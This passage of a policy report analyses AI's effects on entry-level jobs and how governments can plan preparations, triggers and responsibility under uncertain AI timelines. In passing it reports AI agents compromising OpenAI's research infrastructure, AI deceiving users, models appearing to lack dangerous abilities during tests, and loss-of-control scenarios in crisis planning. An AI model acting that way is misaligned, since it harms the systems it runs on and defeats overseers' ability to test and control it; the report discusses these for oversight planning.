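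Some employers cut staff before AI is ready. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had made them because of AI they were actually using. A developer's early forecast can therefore lead to layoffs even if it turns out to be wrong.

### Fewer openings for young workers

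Layoffs understate AI's effect on employment if employers respond mainly by hiring fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best recent study of entry-level work, uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks their occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do.

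Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had also grown by 10%. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no widespread job losses.

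Employment of young people has fallen mostly because employers have stopped hiring them, not because of dismissals. The declines are largest where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. One possible reason is that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Research described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* fits this explanation. Beginners used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

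The main dispute is whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that critics have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

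Job advertisements provide some evidence against AI as the cause of weaker hiring in the occupations exposed to it. In Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall relative to those for other occupations before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell about equally. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, however, because companies post some jobs they have little intention of filling.

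The two sets of data could both be right. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* argues that, because people age, a general hiring slowdown can look like a decline aimed at the young. Suppose a company has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. Every year 100 of them turn 26, and the company hires 100 new 22-year-olds. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year, the group will shrink to 380, 360, 340 and finally 320, where it will stay. An older group would shrink far less, since most of its members age into it rather than being hired into it. A hiring slowdown that was worst in exposed occupations could therefore produce a gap between young workers in those occupations and young workers elsewhere that widened for about four years, even if employers had nothing against hiring the young.

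If this explanation is right, hiring in exposed occupations fell to a lower level by 2023 and stayed there, so the gap should stop widening by about 2027. If the gap kept growing after that while junior hiring continued to fall, that would be much better evidence of AI's influence. For now, AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody has shown how much. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) likewise found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They estimated that its effect on total unemployment was slight.

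### Decades or years?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that turning new AI methods into products, and getting those products widely used, will remain slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates these steps from the invention of the methods and stresses the large gap between models and useful products. Even with a better model, a company still needs time to redesign its work. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor were uneasy when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won them new supporters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that one product release should not change anyone's view of AI's long-run course.

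Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people will still need to make decisions and answer for the results as models improve. Once AI can make a decision well, a company's competitors can use it too, so people will compete by making harder decisions. Society can preserve accountability through laws and professional norms, but this is partly a hope about what lawmakers and companies will choose. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, but one crane operator can do the lifting of a whole crew, so a company could keep someone accountable and still employ fewer people.

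Their own evidence can also be read more pessimistically. They cite research by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three and a half years, that would leave employment about 10% lower than it would have been without AI. The study can't count people who left to work for themselves, so the true gap may be smaller.

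The case for faster change is that AI avoids some of the work that delayed earlier technologies. Factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors, but an AI agent can run on computers that a company already has. Agents can also do some of the integration work, such as connecting old systems or writing tests, and a new company can design its work around AI from the start. Falling prices would let more companies try these approaches and make it cheaper to have one agent check another's work.

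Businesses have adopted AI somewhat faster than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that 25% of US workplaces now use it, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. In computing and publishing the figure is above 60%. These figures count any workplace that uses AI for even one business function. Growth in adoption has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. The effects on hiring may also be spreading. In August, Goldman called them "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but in an October memo it saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

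The study of GitHub developers partly supports both sides. Releases rose far less than code, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while the three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, so more of the benefit reached releases as the tools improved.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Epoch thinks the 2025 forecasting survey largely supports him, except for the results on AI companies' revenue. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been more accurate about jobs than people who expected mass layoffs, but a few years of evidence is far too little to establish their claim that AI "won't" replace software engineers.

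Better data could distinguish between the two positions. If human bottlenecks persist, growth in the release and use of new software should remain far behind growth in code, even as models improve. If the lags are shrinking, that gap should close, and new companies should be able to match established rivals with far fewer staff. Job losses among experienced workers would also be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, if the losses occurred at companies that were using AI rather than merely announcing it.

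Another approach, which Epoch AI has proposed, is to choose tasks that people regularly do at work and keep testing how well AI does them. If AI could do nearly all of an engineer's tasks and companies still needed as many engineers, the remaining obstacles would lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also want data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work without proper supervision. A steady rise would suggest that the human checks their argument relies on are weakening.

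### Where the delays are shorter

Employers adopt AI slowly because they need it to work dependably, legally and within an existing organisation. Criminals can use much less reliable AI, and they don't need to reorganise a company, satisfy a regulator or find customers. Suppose an AI agent can break into only one in every twenty computer networks it attacks. No bank would entrust its payments to software that worked 5% of the time, but a criminal who used the agent to attack 50 networks would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

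An attack could therefore come within weeks of criminals obtaining a capable model. If Hassabis is right that the leading labs' capabilities become available to everyone within a few months, restricting access would delay criminals only briefly. Agents can also cause damage without a criminal's involvement, as they did when they compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure in the summer of 2026.

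Defenders still face most of the slow steps in fixing software flaws. AI may find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the repair in minutes, but the hospital has to test the repair, make sure it won't disable medical equipment, and find a time to shut the system down to install it.

How soon a new AI capability affects science depends on the field. A mathematical proof is useful as soon as others can check and understand it, so AI's advances in mathematics produced results almost immediately. A drug designed by AI still has to go through clinical trials, which usually take years.

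A single date for AGI hides these differences. Suppose AGI, as Hassabis defines it, arrives in January 2029. Hospitals and banks would have needed stronger cyber defences well before then, because breaking into a network does not require the full range of human abilities. Young programmers would already have faced several years of weak hiring, whatever the cause. Large job losses among experienced workers might not come until the 2030s, if they came at all. A government that scheduled all its preparations for January 2029 would be years late in protecting hospitals, and might redesign unemployment insurance before it knew which workers would need it.

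## How can preparation be planned when the date is uncertain?

Planners can prepare for the effects of an AI advance without knowing its date, but they need a range of plausible dates and the lead time of each measure, which is the time between deciding on the measure and having it working. By comparing the lead times with the range of dates, they can see which measures have to start now and which can wait for better evidence.

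The comparison has five steps:

1. Define the event as something an observer could recognise, such as "AI can do most of a junior accountant's work", rather than "AGI".
2. Turn the developer's date into a range by multiplying the remaining time by plausible delay factors.
3. Add the lag between the new ability and the effect that calls for a response.
4. Compare the result with the lead time of each measure.
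5. Decide whether to act now, to prepare part of the measure and wait for a trigger, or only to watch.

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that starts a planned measure. The more warning a trigger gives, the more of the work can wait for it. If a measure takes 36 months and the trigger would come 12 months before the harm, planners have to finish 24 months of work before the trigger occurs. If the measure takes only six months, they only have to watch for the trigger and can start work when it occurs.

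### A worked example

Suppose a developer says that AI will be able to do most of a junior accountant's work in 24 months. A government is considering a programme of income support and retraining for people who lose such jobs. Officials think it would take 36 months to pass the law, hire staff and open training places. All figures in this example are illustrative.

Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply company leaders' forecasts by 1 to 3, which turns 24 months into a range of 24 to 72. If the ability arrives at month 24, the programme will be a year late. If it arrives at month 72, officials could wait three years before starting the programme. They therefore need to judge how likely the dates in between are. They might give a 30% chance that the ability arrives between months 24 and 36, 25% for the following year, 20% for the year after that and 15% for the last year of the range, leaving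 10% for a later arrival or none.

If job losses began as soon as AI could do the work, a programme started today would have a 30% chance of being late. Waiting a year would raise that to 55%, and waiting two years to 75%. Employers usually need time to adopt AI, though. With a 12-month lag, a programme started today would be ready just in time even in the earliest case. The chance of being late would be 30% after a one-year wait and 55% after two. The lag is also uncertain, and it can be negative, since some employers cut staff because they expect AI to gain abilities it doesn't yet have.

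The delay factors are the weakest part of the calculation, because Todd's range is for forecasts about six months ahead. When six months becomes eighteen, the delay can be described as a tripled wait or a one-year slip. If longer forecasts also slip by up to a year, rather than tripling, 24 months becomes 24 to 36. Without a lag, a programme started today would then almost certainly be late. AI can also arrive early. OpenAI's forecast of significant scientific discoveries had a delay factor of about 0.4, which would turn 24 months into ten. Officials should therefore try several ranges and see whether their decision changes. If the early dates worry them, they can look for a quicker substitute, such as extending existing unemployment benefits.

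### When preparing is worth the cost

A measure that would be ready in time may still not be worth its cost. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that the measure would avoid, and p the probability that people will need the measure and that it will be ready when they do. Preparing costs C whether or not the need arises. Not preparing costs L if it does, which over many similar decisions comes to p × L on average. Preparing therefore pays when:

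p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, a farmer who can spend $200 to save a $1,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 20%.

Suppose the accountants' programme costs $2 billion and would avoid $10 billion in losses, which gives the same 20% threshold. With a 12-month lag, there is a 90% chance that the ability will arrive within the range and that a programme started today will be ready in time. But AI might learn to do the work without many accountants losing their jobs. If officials think there is a 40% chance of large job losses once the ability arrives, p is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

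| Change in assumptions | p | Loss avoided if needed | Average saving | Cost | Does preparing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | $10 billion | $3.6 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Start a year later | 24% | $10 billion | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| Start two years later | 14% | $10 billion | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Chance of large job losses is 15% | 13.5% | $10 billion | $1.35 billion | $2 billion | No |
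| Programme avoids half as much loss | 36% | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2 billion | No |

The calculation undervalues a late programme by treating it as worthless, when it would still help people who lost their jobs after it opened. It also shows that a date alone can't settle the decision, because two officials who accept the same timeline will reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of large job losses at 40% and the other at 15%, and no developer's timeline includes that probability.

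When L is very large, the rule can justify almost any measure. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a $2 billion measure that would prevent it is worth its cost if the catastrophe has at least a 0.02% chance of happening. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every additional safety investment this way by citing extreme risks. Counting only the loss that the measure would avoid guards against this. If the $2 billion would prevent only one in a hundred such catastrophes, the required probability rises to 2%.

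### Measures that are useful at any date

A measure is easier to justify if it would also be useful for other reasons. An official who puts the chance of large job losses at 15% would reject the accountants' programme, because it would save only $1.35 billion on average. But suppose the programme would also save $2 billion in an ordinary recession, and the chance of one is 50%. That adds $1 billion to the average saving, bringing it to $2.35 billion, which is more than the programme costs.

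Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments develop technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from a technology quite unlike today's. Governments would also need the expertise, evaluations and trend tracking to know when to start their other measures.

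Upgrading unemployment insurance is another candidate, because faster systems would help in any recession. Anthropic (2026) points out in its June economic policy framework that many US states still run the insurance on old computer systems, which could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* applies the same reasoning to policy in general, and prefers programmes that can handle any economic shock to ones designed for AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying help for workers.

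Some measures have to start early because they take time to become valuable. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, beginning with children and the workers most exposed to AI. At an illustrative return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,160 in three years and $1,630 in ten. The company concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future.

### Building in stages

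Planners can also divide a measure into stages, paying for the slow and cheap parts now and postponing the expensive ones. London's flood defences are a well-developed example. A major change to them takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to a case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024), and nobody knows exactly how fast the sea will rise. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a plan that maintains and upgrades the existing defences while postponing the decision on the Thames Barrier's future. The agency reviews indicators such as sea level every five years and updates the plan every ten. It intends to choose an option for the barrier by 2040 and have it in place by 2070, but the reviews can move these dates. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* describes such plans as combining "low-regret short-term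 actions" with long-term options.

The accountants' programme could work the same way. Suppose that passing the law and building the payment system takes 24 months and costs $200 million, while hiring staff and opening training places takes another 12 months and costs $1.8 billion. The government does the first stage now and spends the $1.8 billion only after a trigger. If the trigger is AI's ability to do accountants' work, it comes 12 months before the job losses, which is just enough time for the second stage.

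In 100 possible futures, the ability arrives within the range in 90 but leads to large job losses in only 36. A trigger based on the ability alone would produce 54 false alarms. Officials might reduce these to 18 by also requiring a sign that employers were about to replace people, such as a fall in junior hiring at firms that use AI. But the stricter trigger could miss some of the 36 futures with large job losses.

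| Plan | Average cost | Average loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole programme now | $2.00 billion | $3.60 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Wait for the ability | $1.82 billion | $3.60 billion | $1.78 billion |
| Use a stricter trigger that misses nothing | $1.17 billion | $3.60 billion | $2.43 billion |
| Use a stricter trigger that misses a quarter of real cases | $1.01 billion | $2.70 billion | $1.69 billion |

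Waiting for the ability to appear gains little, because it appears in nearly every possible future. The stricter trigger is much better than the crude one if it catches every real case, but worse if it misses a quarter of them.

GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* proposes stages of this kind for the United States: collecting frequent data on AI use and job changes, planning a rapid response, and starting early to design an assistance programme that could grow with the number of people affected. AI would need far more frequent monitoring than the Thames does. METR's latest estimate is that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow about tenfold between annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

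### Choosing a trigger

What should trigger a measure depends on how quickly harm follows a new AI ability. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models can demonstrably do, before any release, and plan them for the earlier plausible dates. They would base economic measures on observed effects such as job losses and changes in wages, which usually develop over years. But they add that the legislative and administrative work needed for better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits also takes years. A government that waited for job losses before starting this work would leave workers unprotected when they most needed help.

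Humanitarian agencies already use triggers that release money before a disaster. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, noted that people can do a great deal between a warning and a disaster, such as evacuating, but often miss the chance. They proposed that an agency, weather services and local communities agree on the actions worth taking once a forecast reaches a certain probability, with a budget for each. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre accepts that the agency will sometimes act "in vain". Weather services can check their probabilities against thousands of past forecasts, but AI forecasters have very few, which is a good reason to base AI triggers on measurements rather than on anyone's timeline.

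Anthropic ties its proposed measures to the US unemployment rate. At around 5%, it would prepare with measures such as the investment accounts and wage insurance. At around 10%, it would support expanding unemployment insurance and adopting rules that slow the pace of displacement. For unemployment above historical peaks, it is still studying options such as a universal basic income. People understand the unemployment rate and the government publishes it every month, but it is a blunt measure of AI's effects. It was 4% in November 2026, although employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had already fallen. Reaching 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work. The rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Anthropic recommends watching labour force participation, wages and underemployment as well.

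OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Someone would have to decide which disruption was AI-driven, and monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are too erratic to base that decision on. A trigger of 10,000 such cuts a month would have expanded the help in May 2026 and could have withdrawn it by October, when many people laid off in May might still have been looking for work.

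Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* avoids this problem by expanding unemployment insurance when layoffs spike, whatever the reason. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises another part of OpenAI's plan, temporary help for workers affected by "industry-specific displacement", by comparing it to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme whose eligibility rules were too restrictive. Expanding benefits regardless of the cause would sometimes mean spending money on layoffs that AI didn't cause, but the money would still go to people who had lost their jobs.

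### If-then commitments

Developers' safety policies also use triggers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains their general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model.

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerns chemical and biological weapons. It applies if a model's guidance could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot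 meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Testing for the ability directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tasks is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the ability is close. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026 when it restricted work on Astra after early evidence of critical cyber capabilities. Widening the buffer reduces misses but produces more false alarms, as with the accountants' trigger.

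People who disagree about timelines can still support the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will expect the commitment to require safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the ability is decades away will expect little more than testing until then. Developers still need forecasts, because safeguards take time to prepare. The Carnegie Endowment piece recommends that developers estimate when the ability will arrive and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then.

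If-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, as most job losses do. Voluntary commitments are also unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and Karnofsky suggests that early versions include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. It adds that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

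### Starting from the response

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, which does not require a date. Defence and homeland security planners already use this method, which starts from what a state must be able to do in many different crises. Here "capability" means something a government can do, such as shutting down a deployed AI system, not an ability of AI. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact instead, and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

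Planners first assemble scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha and colleagues used four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber attacks. Within each kind they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to cover up to eight combinations. Planners then rate every government capability against every scenario, asking whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities. They could follow a "no-regret" rule and favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or they could count only those that would change the course of a crisis.

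In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list and judged that a government could not improvise 12 of those 13 in time. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system was decisive in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. For biological and cyber attacks, existing institutions could supply more of what a government would need.

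These results are tentative, since the researchers made the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios in an earlier US planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed its list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. But the recommendations that follow from the pilot take little effort and are sensible even if the rankings are wrong. They are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check beforehand that it has working contacts with developers and allied governments.

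According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. Looking only two years ahead gives too little warning for measures that take longer to build. If officials noticed the accountants' job losses only when they were 24 months away, a programme that took 36 months to set up would arrive at least a year late. The UK also tests its ability to respond to crises through a National Capabilities Assessment, but this lacks a set of AI scenarios. Capability-based planning would help to fill that gap by identifying what a state should be able to do, though it does not specify what should trigger paying for the expensive parts.

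### Preparing too early

A government that spends money preparing for an AI crisis that never comes could have used that money for something else. Early regulation has drawbacks that are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than start-ups, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody pursues. These are strong arguments against expensive measures that make sense only if AGI is close. They are much weaker against a $200 million first stage, or against repairs to unemployment insurance that a government should make anyway.

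An early programme can also help the wrong people. The Argument gives a hypothetical example in which Congress subsidised wages or training for radiologists when they seemed likely to lose their jobs. It says a programme for early-career workers could be similarly misdirected if mid-career workers turned out to need the help. Anthropic sees a similar danger in some of its own proposals. Measures that help people through a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they would tie income more closely to employment. The company expects to phase some of them out in that case, but people who benefit from a programme usually resist its removal. An expiry date in the original law would make withdrawal easier, as would basing eligibility on lost income rather than occupation.

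False alarms can damage a government's credibility. Under the cost-loss rule, the farmer should protect the crop at any frost risk above 20%, but warnings issued at exactly 20% will be wrong four times out of five, and farmers may stop listening. Roulston and Smith (2004) built this reaction into the cost-loss model and found that forecasters can do better by warning only at a higher probability than the rule recommends. This advice applies mainly to measures that rely on public trust. Officials can upgrade a payment system at a 20% risk without alarming anyone. They should have much better evidence before they tell students to abandon accountancy, because students who give up a career over a false alarm have good reason to ignore the next warning.

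### When triggers fail

Testers can miss even a well-chosen trigger. A model may seem to lack a dangerous ability during tests but show it later when someone writes better prompts, trains it further or gives it more tools. The Carnegie Endowment piece therefore recommends giving skilled testers the time and resources to get the best performance they can from a model.

People may also see a threshold crossed and do nothing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI seemed to deceive its users. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies should now pause. The example shows how quickly people get used to new abilities, but it doesn't show that agreed triggers fail, because nobody had made these commitments.

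Sarma and colleagues observed the same habituation when AI passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy. They doubt that anyone can specify thresholds and the right responses well in advance, so they prefer triggers that prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But a reassessment can end in further delay. Automatic triggers are better for measures that a government can easily reverse, such as longer unemployment benefits. For costly or permanent measures, such as a new tax system, the trigger could oblige the government to decide by a fixed date.

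Anyone who stands to lose when a trigger is met has a reason to keep it from being met. A developer that runs its own tests can choose easy ones or stop testing, and employers can omit AI from the reasons they give on a layoff notice. Independent testing and combining several indicators from different sources both make this harder. A government that relied on payroll records, job advertisements and benefit claims would be harder to mislead than one that relied on employers' layoff notices.

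Since 1970, a US programme has extended unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but Anthropic notes that its triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states. For measures that take a long time to put in place, planners can also set a date for deciding even if no trigger has fired. The Environment Agency has set 2040 as that date for the Thames Barrier.

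## On what grounds is responsibility for preparation assigned, and to whom?

In the example, the government both ran and paid for the accountants' programme. It could instead have charged the firms that replaced the accountants, or the developer that sold those firms the AI. Writers on ethics and law offer five main grounds for assigning a duty to prepare. The duty might fall on whoever causes the risk, profits from it, is able to act, holds a public mandate, or has a special relation to the people affected, as an employer has to its staff and a school to its students.

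A duty to prepare differs from liability, which arises after harm. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the many meanings of "responsible" with the story of a sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship, and a court then held him criminally responsible for his negligence. A duty to prepare for AI would be like his responsibility for the passengers, which began before the ship left port and would have existed even if the voyage had gone well.

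### A town loses its main office employer

Suppose an insurance company employs 1,200 people to process claims in a town of 20,000. It buys AI agents from a developer and cuts 800 jobs that each paid $50,000 a year. The company saves $40 million a year in wages and pays the developer $8 million, so it gains $32 million. The cafés near the office lose their lunchtime customers. These figures are illustrative.

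Both the developer and the insurer helped to cause the losses. Environmental law often makes polluters pay for the damage they do, and the same reasoning would make these two companies pay for the clerks' retraining. The insurer is the more direct cause, because it could have kept its staff and used the agents to settle claims faster. But neither company has committed a legal wrong. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees. The court held that they had suffered a loss but no legal injury, and English and American law still treats fair competition this way. Anyone who wants to charge the developer or the insurer therefore has to explain why the clerks' loss is more like damage from pollution than a loss from fair competition.

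Profit can create a duty even where nobody is at fault. Philosophers have developed this idea, the beneficiary-pays principle, mainly in debates about climate change. In the town, it would assign responsibility to the insurer, which gains four times as much as the developer receives. But if competition forces the insurer to pass its savings on to 400,000 policyholders, each will pay $80 less a year, and no company will have a large profit to share. Only a government could then collect some of the money, through taxes.

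Being able to help can give someone a duty to do so, even if they neither caused the harm nor gained from it. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything comparably important, just as a passer-by ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child. In the town, several actors could help in different ways. The developer may know a year ahead that its agents will be able to handle claims, the insurer knows which jobs it plans to cut, and the national government can raise money. But each may wait for another to act.

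Governments have a public mandate to protect their residents. Similarly, under the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies must respect people's rights. The town council has the most direct mandate here but little money to carry it out. If it levied a 2% income tax, it would lose $800,000 a year in tax on the clerks' wages just as more residents needed its help.

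The remaining ground for responsibility is a special relation between the parties. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that such duties arise from dependence, because people have particular responsibilities to those who are especially vulnerable to their choices. The clerks depend on the insurer more than on anyone else in the example. In its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, Partnership on AI asks companies to work with affected workers on a plan for each risk the companies identify, starting with the most severe. A café owner who loses half her customers has no such relation with the insurer, and neither do the students at the local college who are training to process claims. The college owes those students something, but it may never have taught the 800 clerks.

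### When the grounds disagree

The philosopher David Miller argued in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) that no single principle can settle such cases. He proposed considering all of each actor's connections to the people who need help, and giving the main responsibility to whoever has the strongest connection. For the clerks, this would probably be the insurer, which made the decision, gained from it and employed them. For the café owner, it would be a government. The approach is sensible but leaves much to judgement, because two people can agree on every connection and still disagree about how much weight to give each one.

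The grounds also begin to apply at different times. Two years before the layoffs, the insurer has not dismissed anyone or saved any wages, and perhaps nobody in the town knows that it will automate. A duty based on harm already caused or profit already made arises too late for a measure that takes 36 months to set up. The council, the college and the national government have their mandates and relations from the start, so they are better placed to begin the slow work. A government could later recover some of the cost from the companies that gained.

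Governments can charge companies for a risk before anyone suffers harm. American banks pay premiums into a fund that repays depositors when a bank fails, though most never fail. A levy on automation could work similarly, but someone would have to estimate each company's contribution to job losses in advance, and economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has affected so far.

A developer's own forecasts add to its responsibility. A company that tells investors its agents will do most office work within two years cannot reasonably say later that nobody could have foreseen the layoffs. This holds even if the agents take much longer than two years, because the company's duty depends partly on what it believed. The same argument does not apply to an employer that never made or relied on the forecast.

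### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of expert opinion on the question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons after each round, and can then revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

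The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were and how responsible each was for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable" or "primarily responsible").

| Kind of actor | What it does | In the town |
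|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developer | Creates general-purpose AI models | The company that trained the model behind the agents |
| Specialised developer | Creates AI for a particular use or industry | A firm that adapts the model to insurance claims |
| Deployer | Puts AI to work in an organisation, product or service | The insurer |
| Governance actor | Makes or enforces laws, standards or guidelines for AI | Lawmakers and regulators |
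| Infrastructure provider | Supplies computing power or data | A cloud company |
| User | Uses or relies on AI without changing it much | The 400 remaining staff |
| Affected stakeholder | Feels the effects of AI's decisions or outputs indirectly | The dismissed clerks and the café owner |

General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors did on most. Affected stakeholders received median responsibility ratings of only 2 to 3 on most risks, although their median vulnerability ratings were 4 to 5 on nearly all. One expert explained that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Other experts held developers most responsible because a model's design choices affect everyone who later uses it.

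The split between who is vulnerable and who is responsible also exists outside AI. Airline passengers are the people most at risk in a crash, but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study by the same team, notes that aviation and similar industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act. For AI, these are new or missing. The team concludes that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, since a company that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

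Not all the panellists agreed. One argued that users should often bear more responsibility than developers, because a manufacturer blamed for knife crime would make blunt knives. Another rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for addressing fraud, comparing them to judges, whom nobody holds responsible for the crimes they try. On this view, a regulator's duty is to make the right company act. In the town, a government could owe the clerks an unemployment system of its own, and separately owe them a law requiring the insurer to give notice.

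### Responsibility for job losses

Job losses fall mainly under the risk that the study calls "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", on which 66 panellists claimed expertise. The experts gave this risk an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, making it one of five risks they put above 10%.

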